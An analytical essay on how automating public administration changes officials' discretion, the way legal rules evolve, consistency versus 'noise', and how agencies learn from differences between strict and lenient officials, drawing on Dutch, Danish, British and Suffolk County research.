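In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2021) surveyed inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority in 2018 to find out whether officials feel they have lost discretion. These inspectors visit businesses such as slaughterhouses, restaurants and farms. The authority was introducing INSPECT, a system that generated a verdict on whether a business complied with the rules, based largely on the observations the inspector entered. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

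Of the 549 inspectors in the final sample, 82 used INSPECT. They reported less discretion than their colleagues and a more legalistic approach, meaning that they applied rules rigidly and emphasised sanctions. They also scored higher on "accommodation", which in this study means taking other people's opinions into account, such as how fellow inspectors apply a protocol. De Boer and Raaphorst had expected them to score lower, but inspectors may check what colleagues do in order to be consistent, which was one of the aims of INSPECT. Users and non-users did not differ detectably in how far they explained the rules and weighed mitigating circumstances.

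These differences were small. Only the one in legalistic enforcement was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, while those in accommodation and perceived discretion were significant at the looser 10 percent level. The survey measured perceived discretion with a single statement, about whether working with the authority's intervention policy felt like a harness. Inspectors who used INSPECT may have differed from the others before they started using it. De Boer and Raaphorst found no sign that the loss of perceived discretion explained the more legalistic approach. They suggest that the software may have steered inspectors towards the rules directly, because inspectors had to record their observations in it. The minister responsible stopped the project in 2019 because of its cost and poor management.

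Officials may also keep discretion that their managers can no longer see. Zouridis and colleagues describe research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found in two Dutch cases that staff could still interpret rules and make choices after automation. But reports and information systems had replaced much of the personal contact between frontline staff and the managers, lawyers and policymakers who supervised them. In Jorna and Wagenaar's view, automation had concealed discretion instead of moving it.

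*Discretion and Public Digitalisation* (Petersen, 2021) draws on three years of fieldwork in two Danish municipalities. The Danish government wanted to replace discretion with objective criteria and expected AI and automation to produce better decisions than people. Petersen instead describes discretion in social work as something that colleagues negotiate with one another, and that affects which information they gather, share and record. One study in the dissertation, *"We Would Never Write That Down"*, written with three colleagues, examines how officials classify unemployed people and the difficulties this creates for AI. A predictive model can learn only from the records it has, so if caseworkers leave out the impression that decided a case, the model will connect the outcome with whatever they did write down.

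*Automating street-level discretion* (Northcott, 2025), a review article in the Policy Studies Journal, found that technology changed officials' discretion by removing face-to-face contact, standardising procedures and helping managers to monitor staff. But not all of its effects reduced officials' judgement, as it also increased the exchange of information and supported their decisions. Officials found various ways to resist standardisation, and Northcott suggests that the technology may change their professional identities as well as their tasks. Together with the Dutch and Danish research, the review suggests that officials keep some discretion when software is introduced, though none of these studies measures how much. Language models make it even harder to establish where discretion goes, because a model may exercise some judgement of its own in each case.

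### How a designer's discretion differs from an official's

An official can wait for an unusual case to arrive before deciding how to handle it. In the case of Doris, the imaginary claimant who was too ill to apply for Universal Credit on time, the official has her file and her medical evidence. The designer of an automated system has to decide in advance how it will treat everyone who claims late because of illness, without knowing who they will be. Hartzog told Ars Technica that with automated enforcement "you have to be able to predict different circumstances".

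Designers can try to anticipate unusual cases. Crootof, writing mainly about judges, accepts that people can build some sensitivity to context into a system, but considers this a poor substitute for a person's judgement when the rule is applied. The system may still be running years later, or in a place with different customs, and even a careful designer cannot ask the person affected what happened in their case.

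Working at a distance also has advantages. A designer may have months to consult lawyers and test the software on old cases, whereas one court Lipsky described disposed of most of its cases in a minute or less. A designer who never meets the applicants cannot favour a friend or penalise someone whose manner they dislike. The software can still disadvantage some groups, for instance if the designer relies on records that are less complete for immigrants than for other people.

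The most important difference is perhaps the number of people affected. An official who misreads a rule harms the people whose cases that official handles, and a colleague may read the rule correctly, but a designer's misreading affects everyone to whom the rule applies. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes American benefit systems in which programmers had embedded erroneous rules, more often through error or inattention than on purpose. The systems cut or ended people's benefits without explanation and lacked the audit trails that could have shown why. Where the programmers did not know they were departing from the law, these were mistakes rather than deviations, though the harm to the people who lost money was the same.

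Designers can also choose a reading of the law that a court later rejects, as an administrative court did with the way the designers of the Dutch student grant system had coded the rules on travel expenses. Bovens and Zouridis consider such choices closer to writing rules than to applying them, so their main concern is political control over the designers. They found little such control in the Dutch cases. Politicians had approved new regulations and spending on computers but had never openly debated whether they wanted automated agencies of this kind.

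Hartzog and colleagues propose keeping some discretion close to the individual case. They divide law enforcement into detecting an offence, judging it and acting on the judgement. They argue that an agency that automates one stage should deliberately preserve human judgement in another. A city with automatic cameras might have an officer review each photograph before sending a fine. This would protect a driver who moved aside for an ambulance, but it would use some of the money the cameras save, and the officer might approve almost everything without looking closely.

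### What happens to the steps from deviation to rule

A deviation can begin only if an official notices that a rule does not fit. When a computer decides 77 percent of child benefit cases, no official sees most of the files. Parents may notice a problem, but no one considers it unless they object. Officials who still enter data can deviate by changing the facts, so the software encourages workarounds. Zouridis and colleagues mention staff who manipulated information to get the outcome they wanted. The resulting decision looks normal, much like the Florida officers' discounted tickets.

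An official's choice spreads from colleague to colleague, but a designer's applies to every new case as soon as the agency starts using the software. No official has first tried the designer's choice on a few files, and nobody still follows the old practice as a comparison.

People with authority may then find it harder to learn what is happening. Zouridis and colleagues report that managers in system-level agencies check how many decisions the system produces, not their content. In the child benefit and tax systems, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software, which had grown over many years. INSPECT required inspectors to get permission to depart from a verdict, which could have helped because a supervisor would hear of every open deviation. But the requirement may also have led some inspectors to accept a verdict they thought was wrong, or to adjust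 their observations until the verdict suited them.

A supervisor who approves of a deviation can no longer turn it into general practice just by telling staff or revising a manual. Someone also has to update the software, which may make the rule harder to change. This gives developers a say, because they can tell managers whether a change is feasible and what it would cost.

Automation has also allowed rules to change without an official deviating from them. Designers build a system that handles a rule in a certain way, and lawmakers later change the rule to suit the system. Zouridis and colleagues observe that Dutch authorities adapted laws and harmonised legal concepts with the software where necessary. The British government did something similar in 2023 when it amended the backdating limit for Universal Credit, making a limitation of the software the legal limit for every claimant, including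 Doris.

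## Why might consistent application stop rules from changing?

Software that gives the same outcome to every case with the same recorded facts may also make the underlying rule harder to change. Several legal scholars have made versions of this argument, which rests on three premises:

- Rules improve when practice varies, because departures from a rule show where it fails and what might replace it.
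- Uniform application removes this variation.
- No other source of correction, such as appeals or elections, fully makes up for the loss.

If all three hold, an agency that automates a bad rule will tend to keep it longer. They hold in part, mainly for people the official process already overlooks. But a central system also lets an agency correct a rule for everyone at once, and consistent treatment protects people from arbitrary decisions.

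### Do rules need variation in order to improve?

In *The right to break the law?*, Custers (2023) makes the fullest case for variation by comparing legal change with biological evolution. Members of a species vary because of small differences in their DNA, and those better suited to their surroundings are more likely to reproduce. An antelope with slightly longer legs, for example, may outrun a predator and pass the trait on. Custers argues that deviations from rules supply the variation in law. They come from civil disobedience, from police forces too small to pursue every offence, and from officials and judges who use discretion. Selection happens when authorities stop enforcing a rule or lawmakers repeal it. Species with more genetic variation tend to survive better, and Custers similarly expects a legal system without deviation to become outdated and lose public support as ideas of fairness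 change.

Blasphemy laws are the main example. Many Western countries made it a crime to show contempt for a god or for sacred objects. In the 1970s and 1980s the authorities stopped enforcing these laws, and many of the countries, including Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and New Zealand, have since repealed them. Practice changed before the text did, as the theory predicts. But the sequence does not prove that the lack of enforcement led to repeal. A decline in religious belief may have caused both, and people have little reason to campaign against a law that nobody enforces.

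Custers concedes that most deviations, like most mutations, do no good. Their value lies in giving lawmakers and courts a range of options. Custers also accepts that evolution does not always mean improvement, since the rules that survive are those best adapted to current values. This matters more in law than in biology because every harmful deviation affects a person. In Florida, minority drivers paid full fines while officers more often gave white drivers a discount. Giving lawmakers and courts another option would do little for the drivers who paid in full.

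The comparison fails for selection, because legislators choose which rules to keep, whereas nobody chooses which antelopes survive. Rules can also change without variation on the front line, since legislators can copy a rule from another country, commission a study, or write a rule that no official has ever tried. Officials can campaign openly for a new policy, as the Israeli social workers did. Lawmakers make deliberate changes often. By Custers's own figures, existing Dutch laws are amended every five years on average, and the European Union has adopted about 1,200 regulations a year.

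Still, legislators can only fix problems they know and care about, and counting amendments does not show how many helped people whom a rule did not fit. Custers points to apartheid South Africa and racial segregation in the United States, where the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules themselves. People who suffered under those rules had to disobey before anyone would negotiate. The case for variation is strongest in such cases. Deviations should also be useful more often than random mutations, because officials usually depart from a rule for a reason.

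Custers also describes a statewide ban on traffic cameras in Iowa, whose supporters thought drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with an offence. The newspaper report cited for this covers only a vote in the Iowa Senate in February 2018. A bill must pass both chambers and go to the governor, so the vote shows that one chamber objected to the cameras but did not by itself ban them.

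### Does uniform application remove the variation?

Custers distinguishes two ways technology enforces rules. Surveillance detects an offence after someone has committed it, as a speed camera does. "Technoregulation" makes the offence impossible or very difficult. For example, software can stop a drone from flying near an airport. A website can block customers from continuing until they accept all its terms, whereas a customer with a paper contract could cross out a clause before signing.

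This difference affects people's ability to challenge a rule. A driver can speed past a camera, receive the fine and contest it in court, but the drone pilot cannot break the rule, so no case arises. The Universal Credit software was more like the drone, because staff could exceed its limit on backdating only by processing a claim by hand.

Surveillance reduces variation mainly by removing a practical reason for leniency. A police force with few officers has to let minor offences go. Once cameras detect the offences and computers send out the fines, the force no longer has to choose which offences to pursue. Custers expects that authorities will also find it harder to ignore an offence that a system has flagged, but cites research on number-plate readers, which produce so many alerts that officers frequently turn them off.

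Some variation also remains in automated systems. Officials still decide how to record many of the facts, and programmers automating the same speed limits wrote software that issued very different numbers of tickets. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, argues that not all algorithms are consistent. Rule-coded systems are fairly predictable, but machine-learning systems work from patterns that nobody has specified.

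However, the variation that survives automation is often less useful for correcting a rule. If an official changes a date to get a claimant paid, the file looks like an ordinary case. If a model gives an erratic answer, that does not mean someone who met the claimant judged the rule to be wrong. Automation can weaken feedback without making every decision identical, because it removes deliberate departures from the rule that a colleague or supervisor might have noticed. An agency loses less if its staff already did not report such departures, like the British officers who threw cannabis away without recording it.

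Uniform decisions may also leave AI systems with less to learn from. Custers gives the example of a driver who speeds on the way to a hospital. A system that learns from past cases could come to recognise this as a possible excuse, but if every speeding driver in the records received the same fine, it would have no exceptions to learn from.

### Can other channels make up for the loss?

Appeals, courts and elections continue when an agency automates its decisions. Whether they can correct a rule depends partly on what has become fixed, which may be the rule's wording, the agency's interpretation of it, or what the public expects of a fair decision.

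#### The wording

Crootof argues that software adds a barrier to changing rules, which she calls "technological–legal lock-in". Legislators can still amend a statute that a computer applies, but once an agency has translated a rule into code, changing the rule also means changing the code. The agency needs money and technical staff, and has to overcome its own inertia and any lobbying by groups that benefit from the current system. Crootof warns of a "technological deep state" that could frustrate a new government's policies.

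Britain changed its backdating limit to suit the software, and the tangled code of the Dutch child benefit and tax systems presumably makes any change risky. But neither case shows that software forced a government to abandon a reform it wanted, which would be stronger evidence for Crootof's claim.

Rules in software are also harder to see. Crootof compares them with the highways, railway tracks and zoning that American communities used after 1948 to reinforce racial segregation. The effects have lasted, but people now often attribute them to residents' choices about where to live. Similarly, a claimant whose online form has no box for an earlier start date may not realise that someone decided to leave it out, and people are unlikely to campaign against a decision they don't know was made.

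A central system does, however, make a correction much easier to spread. British police chiefs issued guidance on cannabis warnings in 1999, but it seems barely to have reached officers on the street. An agency that updates its software does not have to persuade thousands of staff to read a memo and change their habits, because the new rule applies to the next case in every office. Lock-in makes the first step harder, but the later ones take almost no effort. Automation may therefore speed up reforms that ministers already want and slow down those that depend on somebody far from the centre noticing a problem.

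Crootof accepts that a society may sometimes want a rule to be hard to change, which is why countries protect basic rights in constitutions. But people chose to make constitutions difficult to amend, whereas a benefits rule might become almost as rigid because the agency has no budget for new software. Lock-in also gives the legislature in office at the time more power over later ones.

#### The interpretation

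*Code-Driven Law* (Hildebrandt, 2020) is more concerned with interpretation. Legislators often use open terms such as "reasonable" or "good faith" and leave courts to work out what they mean in cases that nobody foresaw. Software that follows written conditions cannot apply such terms unless someone defines exactly what each one covers before the first case arrives. Hildebrandt says this folds enactment, interpretation and application "into one stroke", and concludes that code freezes the future.

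For example, Regulation 26, the British rule on late claims, depends on what a claimant could reasonably have done. A programmer could replace that test with a list of circumstances, such as a hospital stay of a certain length or a recorded failure of the website. The list might handle most claims well, but it would probably not include a flood that cut off a village for two weeks, and the agency would have to add an exception. Hildebrandt expects agencies to keep adding exceptions without ever covering every case.

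Hildebrandt does not think machine learning solves the problem either. A model may find new patterns in recent data, but it learns from decisions that people have already made, and someone still has to choose the threshold at which the system acts. An agency might stop payments when the estimated risk of fraud passes 80 percent, and that figure is an interpretation of how much suspicion the law requires.

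Hildebrandt's argument fits rule-coded systems best. A language model can interpret the word "reasonably" in each new case and take into account a flood that no programmer mentioned. But an agency that wants the same result every time would have to tell the model how to interpret the word. This would fix the interpretation again, more because of the agency's demand for uniformity than because of the technology.

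Courts can still reject an agency's reading, but only if someone brings a case. Custers describes a driver who was speeding because his wife, in the passenger seat, was about to give birth. A speed camera can't take that into account, so the driver has to go to court, where a judge can cancel the fine after hearing his explanation. According to Custers, when technology sets the rule, people might not challenge it because they don't notice it, think a challenge is hopeless, or don't know whom to challenge.

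Appeals offer some reason for optimism. Crootof cites Susan Morse's argument that people will challenge a government system that applies too strict a reading of the law to them, which gives the agency an incentive to be lenient. But Hildebrandt fears that if automated decisions produce a surge of litigation, legislators may restrict the right to appeal in order to keep the savings from automation. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggest that a correction can come very late even when people can still go to court.

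Another possible safeguard is to let officials override the software, but Crootof doubts that this would be enough, because overrides are meant for unusual cases. When values change, a result that once seemed fair may seem unfair in thousands of ordinary cases. An official who overrode all of them would in effect abolish the rule, and few officials would think they had the authority to do that. Officials may also have lost the habit of questioning the software after years of accepting its answers.

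Some legal theorists think Hildebrandt and like-minded scholars overstate the break with ordinary law. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) point out that people design, own and regulate the technology that makes violations impossible or very difficult, and that the law can impose duties on all of them. When a device leaves its users no choice, the law guides the people responsible for the device instead. They also note that modern states already relied on detailed technical rules, such as building safety standards, that leave little room for argument in court.

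The law stays open to argument even when decisions are automated. An administrative court rejected the way the Dutch student grant system handled travel expenses, which showed that the designers' reading of the law was not final. Code determines what an agency does only until somebody successfully objects. For a person without the time or money to object, however, the code may be much the same as the law.

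#### What people expect of justice

The slowest change may be in public attitudes. Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgement, from "codified justice", which favours standard treatment. They argue that AI will both benefit from a turn towards codified justice and encourage it. A review of their article on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, gives the economic reason, which is that codified justice is relatively cheap and companies selling AI can promise faster, more accurate decisions on a large scale.

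As people get used to consistent decisions, they may start to judge officials mainly by whether similar cases had the same result, and an act of mercy would then look like an error. Legislators could still amend a rule and courts could still reinterpret it, but fewer people would ask them to leave room for exceptions.

The Jotwell reviewer illustrates the shift with video refereeing in football. Officials generally treat the video as decisive on whether a goal has been scored, but only as advice to the referee on penalties and sendings-off. Football has traditionally let referees consider fairness as well as the rules. The reviewer worries that video will lead them to consider only accuracy, but thinks it is too soon to say whether that would be bad for the game.

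van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, fears a related loss among judges. Her argument is that people often fail to see others properly, and that law at its best helps them to do better. Many people have wrongly taken the gestures and expressions of autistic people to be meaningless, for example. A judge who has to listen to an autistic defendant may learn to see that person differently, which a system working from a fixed description cannot do. Van Grunsven acknowledges that the law has also taught people to see others as less than human, as the Nuremberg Laws did in Nazi Germany. Technology can help as well. Communication devices have made it easier for others to recognise what non-speaking autistic people think and feel.

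These are predictions, and the evidence for them is limited. Agencies were already standardising decisions before they had AI, as the American federal sentencing guidelines and Britain's 1980 benefit regulations show. Crootof also cites a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman which found that the more AI was involved in a legal decision, the less legitimate people considered it, so at least when the study was done, the public had not come to prefer automated legal decisions.

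### The case for consistency

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has been among the strongest defenders of more uniform decisions. In *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), an interview in The Regulatory Review, Sunstein notes that a judge whose back hurts may rule more harshly that day. The outcome then depends partly on the luck of which judge hears the case and when. Someone who is treated more harshly because of bad luck has a real complaint, even if the variation later helps an agency improve its rules.

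Money awards for pain and suffering and fines for environmental harm may also differ greatly between similar cases. In *Noisy Law*, Sunstein (2025) calls such unjustified variation unpredictable and unfair. Algorithms could reduce it. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) acknowledges that algorithms that learn from discriminatory decisions can perpetuate discrimination, but thinks that well-built ones could help agencies eliminate it.

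Sunstein developed the broader argument with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Olivier Sibony in their 2021 book *Noise*. They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgements that ought to agree. One judge may be harsher than another in general, or only towards certain crimes, and the same judge's decisions may vary with mood or the weather. They consider the objection that removing noise could freeze existing values and leave no room for new ones. They answer that this is a reason to avoid rigid methods of reducing noise, not to keep the noise. An organisation can apply its guidelines consistently and still revise them when values change.

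Rules can be applied consistently and still change. A court system could review its sentencing guidelines every year and give similar offenders similar sentences in the meantime. It is less clear how the people who revise the guidelines would learn that a change was needed. If some judges had been giving lighter sentences for a certain crime, their decisions might have been the first sign that opinion was changing. If those judges had already been made to sentence like the others, the people revising the guidelines would have to find out in some other way.

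*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* argues that the book, by defining noise as unwanted, avoids having to say which variation is worth keeping, and questions why a lenient judge should count as noisy when an average one does not. British cannabis policing shows why this is hard to settle in advance. An officer who let people off in 1995 added to the inconsistency between officers, but a decade later national guidance told officers not to arrest most adults for simple possession. Consistency is clearly valuable where variation comes from a judge's mood or a driver's race, but where it comes from disagreement about what is right, someone has to decide which view counts as noise.

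### Will governments still have a reason to listen?

An agency can know that a rule is hurting people and still leave it in place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and run the state. If AI takes over most of those roles, that dependence weakens, and governments may slowly become less responsive to them without a sudden seizure of power.

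A government that needs thousands of frontline officials to enforce a rule has to keep the rule tolerable to most of them, or they may delay, overlook violations or resign. The police officers Lipsky describes could embarrass their captain by enforcing every parking regulation. Once software coded with the rules makes the decisions, a minister no longer needs the officials' cooperation, and an unpopular rule becomes easier to maintain.

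*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares this future with countries that depend on oil. Their governments get most of their income from oil rather than from citizens' work, so they have less incentive to look after their citizens. The paper overstates the comparison by describing most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela as living in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and their governments spend heavily on public services. They are better examples of how a state can provide for people without giving them much say.

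*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, doubts the argument on the grounds that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. These powers are an important safeguard in a democracy, though Kulveit and colleagues would ask whether governments will keep respecting them once they need voters less. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions an assumption behind such scenarios, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That objection is stronger against predictions about whole societies than against the narrower point about officials, because by 2014 most Dutch child benefit decisions already needed no official's cooperation.

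A stronger reason for caution is that officials who can soften a cruel policy can also obstruct a fair one. Boston's housing staff, for example, hid vacancies to keep the city's projects segregated.

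## What can an agency learn when officials decide differently?

When officials treat similar cases differently, an agency can use the differences to find out how its decisions affect people. If it assigns cases at random, strict and lenient officials receive similar cases, so any later difference in how people fare probably comes from the officials' decisions. An agency can learn this way even if no official reports a problem or thinks a rule is wrong. But the method works only when officials disagree, so the agency loses it if software applies the same standard to every case. The agency can run experiments instead, although they test only options that somebody has already thought of.

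### Comparing strict and lenient officials

*Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes a 1932 study of New Jersey judges who were randomly assigned cases. The harshest judge imprisoned 57.7 percent of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6 percent. In the past two decades, researchers have begun to use such differences to measure the effects of officials' decisions, and Chyn and colleagues count at least 136 studies that do so.

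Suppose a prosecutors' office wants to know whether dropping minor cases leads to more crime. It can't simply compare the people it prosecuted with the people it let go, because prosecutors let people go for reasons, such as a clean record, that also affect whether they reoffend. Comparing prosecutors avoids this problem. Say the office gives 1,000 cases at random to each of two prosecutors. The stricter one drops 30 percent of them, and 24 percent of all 1,000 defendants later reoffend. The more lenient one drops 50 percent, and 20 percent of the defendants reoffend. The estimated effect of dropping a case is the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in treatment rates:

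(0.20 − 0.24) / (0.50 − 0.30) = −0.04 / 0.20 = −0.20

The lenient prosecutor dropped 200 more cases and had 40 fewer reoffenders. If those 200 decisions explain the whole difference, dropping a case reduced the chance of reoffending by 20 percentage points. That estimate applies only to defendants whose cases one prosecutor would drop and the other would pursue.

If both prosecutors drop 30 percent of their cases, the denominator is zero and the effect can't be estimated. If one drops 30 percent and the other 31 percent, the estimate is unreliable, because a chance difference of half a percentage point in reoffending would look like an effect of 50 percentage points.

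The method also requires cases to be assigned to prosecutors at random. Assignment would not be random if the lenient prosecutor specialised in traffic cases, for example. Prosecutors must also affect reoffending only through their decisions about whether to drop cases. Chyn and colleagues give the example of judges who decide whether to detain people before trial and also whether to appoint a lawyer for them. A researcher comparing those judges might attribute the effect of having a lawyer to release.

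The lenient prosecutor should also be willing to drop every case that the strict one would drop. This fails if one is softer on driving offences and the other is softer on drug offences. The 200 extra dropped cases might then be the net result of dropping 300 more driving cases and 100 fewer drug cases, and nobody could tell which group the 40 fewer reoffenders came from. Researchers can check some of these conditions by comparing the files each official received. In *Leniency Designs*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár also offer a test for a weaker version of the last condition, which requires officials to be consistent only on average.

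### Misdemeanour prosecutions in Suffolk County

In *Misdemeanor Prosecution*, Agan, Doleac and Harvey (2021) used this method in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. They studied people accused of non-violent misdemeanours, which are minor crimes such as disorderly conduct, petty theft and driving without a valid licence. Each morning the prosecutor on duty in a courtroom received a large stack of files and had to decide quickly which to pursue. Supervisors scheduled prosecutors by availability, and prosecutors could not choose their cases, so cases were assigned almost at random.

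In the main sample, 315 prosecutors dropped about a fifth of 67,060 cases from 2004 to 2018. Agan and colleagues measured each prosecutor's leniency by how often they dropped other defendants' cases, after allowing for the court, the month and the day of the week. Prosecutors near the lenient end dropped cases 17 percentage points more often than those near the strict end.

Dropping a borderline case reduced the defendant's chance of facing a new criminal complaint within two years by 29 percentage points, from roughly 55 percent to 26 percent. A defendant whose prosecutor scored 10 points higher on leniency was 5.4 percentage points more likely to have the case dropped and, the results imply, about 1.6 percentage points less likely to face a new complaint. As in the invented example, dividing 1.6 by 5.4 gives roughly the 29-point effect. This effect applies only to the borderline group,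 about 10 percent of defendants.

A direct comparison of dropped and prosecuted cases, adjusted for recorded differences, gives a reduction of only 10 points. Agan and colleagues suggest that prosecutors tended to spare people at higher risk of reoffending, perhaps because they saw youth, addiction or mental illness as grounds for a second chance. A prosecutor who followed the people they had spared would therefore have underestimated the benefit of sparing them.

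These defendants most likely benefited because they avoided a criminal record. In Massachusetts, a charge goes on the state's records once the court formally reads it out, even if the defendant is never convicted. A record can make it harder to find work. Among borderline defendants with no earlier record, dropping the case reduced the chance of a new complaint by 81 percent. For people who already had a record, the results were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

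However, new complaints may reflect police decisions as well as new crimes. Officers can see state records from their patrol cars and may be harder on someone with a record. Agan and colleagues found the clearest reductions in offences with victims, where officers have less choice about whether to act, so police behaviour probably doesn't explain the whole result.

The prosecutor's name was also missing from 67 percent of otherwise suitable cases, because busy assistants had not copied it from the paper files. The estimates changed little when the researchers filled in the likely names from the rota patterns. Still, an agency that wants to learn from how its officials' decisions differ has to record who made each decision, including each decision to take no action.

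#### How the study relates to local policy

The study supports a policy that the county had already adopted. Rachael Rollins won the 2018 election for district attorney after promising not to prosecute many minor offences. In March 2019 her office issued 65 pages of instructions to staff, who were to drop or divert 15 common charges by default (Suffolk County District Attorney's Office, *District Attorney Rollins Releases Comprehensive Policy Memo*, 2019). The study came out two years later. Rollins said it showed that "the policies we proposed are working" (Higgins, *Boston Progressives Fear Rollback of Reforms After DA's Early Exit*, 2022), although its main results came from cases from before she took office.

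Agan and colleagues examined the new policy separately. The share of cases dropped rose by 6 percentage points after Rollins took office, and the share of defendants with a new complaint within a year fell by 3 points. If the extra dropped cases caused all of that fall, each one reduced the chance of a new complaint by at least 50 points, and the researchers estimate 59. This effect is about twice as large as the main result, although it was measured over half as long a period, so something else probably contributed to the fall. For example, the police may have stopped bringing some complaints that they expected prosecutors to drop.

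Owusu (2022), in *Presumptive Declination and Diversion in Suffolk County, MA*, followed the policy for longer and found a decrease in reoffending too small to distinguish from zero. This estimate is weaker evidence of a benefit, but it is precise enough to rule out a large increase in reoffending. Prosecutors could and did depart from the policy. They dropped many more driving cases but prosecuted shoplifting and larceny slightly more often than before, and the policy helped Black defendants less than others.

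The research did not ensure that the policy would continue. Rollins left in January 2022, and her successor, Kevin Hayden, declined to commit to a list of charges. His spokesman told Higgins that decisions based mainly on charges become formulaic and that prosecutors must look at people as individuals. Rollins later ran for her old job, but Hayden beat her in the September 2026 primary, as Warren (2026) reported in *AP projects Hayden to win primary for Suffolk County DA seat*. The findings also reached prosecutors elsewhere. *DANY Memo*, a policy memo for prosecutors in Manhattan, cites the study in a footnote on reducing reoffending.

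#### Disability benefits

Researchers have used the same design for decisions about benefits and foster care. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) used the assignment of American claims to different examiners to estimate how disability benefits affect employment. Some borderline applicants get the benefit because a lenient examiner handled their claim, while similar applicants with a stricter examiner do not, so comparing them can show whether the benefit leads people to work less. The comparison cannot settle whether examiners should approve fewer claims, because a benefit for people too ill to work may be serving its purpose even if some recipients would otherwise have struggled on in a job.

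### Outcomes an agency never sees

An agency usually finds out what happens only under the option it chose. As *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains, a lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees only how the people it hired perform. Similarly, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that a court can observe whether a defendant misses a hearing only if it grants bail, and that a child welfare agency sees some outcomes only for the families it investigates. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the outcome that a predictive model learns from.

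*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records estimates how likely an outcome is among people whom officials selected. This may differ from how likely it is among everyone, which is what the agency intended to estimate. Suppose loan officers refuse almost all unemployed applicants but approve a few whom they have good reason to trust, and those few repay reliably. If the officers' reasons are not in the file, the model may rate unemployed people in general as safe borrowers.

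The problem gets worse when a model's own decisions determine which data it receives next. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed this with a simple model of software that tells police where to patrol. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each day the officer goes to one of them, chosen at random in proportion to the number of crimes recorded there so far, and adds any crime they find to the record.

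Suppose a visit to area A uncovers a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to area B 11 percent of the time. If the officer divides the days equally, B produces about 52 percent of the new records, which is its correct share. But if the officer then spends 52 percent of days in B, B produces almost 55 percent of the new records, because it gets more visits and each visit is slightly more likely to uncover a crime. In the long run, dividing days this way sends the officer only to B. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the eventual split depends on chance and on the software's initial records, and the officer never learns that the areas are alike.

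Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California. Based on estimated drug use in two neighbourhoods, 56.7 percent of the police should have gone to the one with more drug use, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error, since residents can report a crime wherever the police are, but did not eliminate it. The researchers found similar problems when they simulated PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities were using.

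Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that gives less weight to crimes found in places the police visit often. If officers go to A nine days in ten, the software discards nine-tenths of the crimes they find there and only a tenth of those they find in B. With this change, the simulations settled close to the right split. The correction relies on recorded crime reflecting actual crime, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reports are skewed by area and type of offence. Their simulations show that such a loop can happen, but not how often it has happened in real police forces.

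Some later research uses disagreement between officials to address the more general problem of missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) starts from the fact that one official may approve a person whom another would refuse, so the agency sees outcomes for some of the kinds of people it often turns away. This is the same idea as comparing strict and lenient prosecutors. But the paper finds that measuring a model's accuracy exactly requires assumptions that it describes as overly strong.

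When officials know things that are not in the file, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can generally narrow the answer only to a range. It gets a single answer by assuming that the file contains everything relevant to who was selected, and that every kind of person had some chance of selection. A system that always refuses certain people gives them no such chance. An agency that replaces disagreeing officials with one uniform system therefore loses a source of evidence about whether the system is right.

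### Learning without inconsistent officials

An agency can create the missing comparison by running a randomised trial, in which it chooses by lot who gets a new treatment and compares them with the rest. If ministers first changed the regulations, DWP could take late claimants who, like Doris, had been too ill to apply, and pay a random half of them for the whole period. It could then check whether those people had fewer debts a year later than the other half.

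A randomized trial is usually more efficient than waiting for officials to disagree. In the invented example, dropping a case had an effect of 20 points, but the two prosecutors' results differed by only 4 points because they treated most defendants alike. If the office could identify the borderline defendants and randomly assign them to two groups, it could drop every case in one group and none in the other. The denominator would then be 1, so the groups' results would differ by the full 20 points, and the office would need far fewer cases to detect the effect.

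Fixed thresholds allow a comparison without a lottery. If a grant goes to households with incomes below £20,000, those with £19,900 and £20,100 are probably much alike apart from the grant, so any later difference between them is likely due to it. Gehrsitz used this method in a 2017 study of speeding, which Agan and colleagues cite as part of the evidence that penalties for driving offences reduce later offences.

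Frontline discretion can spoil a comparison between people just above and just below a threshold. It would do so with Florida's discounted speeding tickets, which do not show how fast people were really driving. If a camera recorded true speeds, drivers just either side of a threshold would be comparable. Applying a rule uniformly can therefore make it easier to learn about the rule, though it gives no information about people far from the threshold.

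*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) proposes lotteries for goods that are too scarce for everyone who deserves them. Jain, Creel and Wilson rely on the philosopher John Broome's idea that a person can have a claim to a good even if someone else's claim is stronger. If one patient has a 51 percent chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has a 49 percent chance, always giving the kidney to the first leaves the second with no chance of getting it, despite an almost equal claim. A weighted lottery gives both patients a chance and slightly favours the one with the stronger claim.

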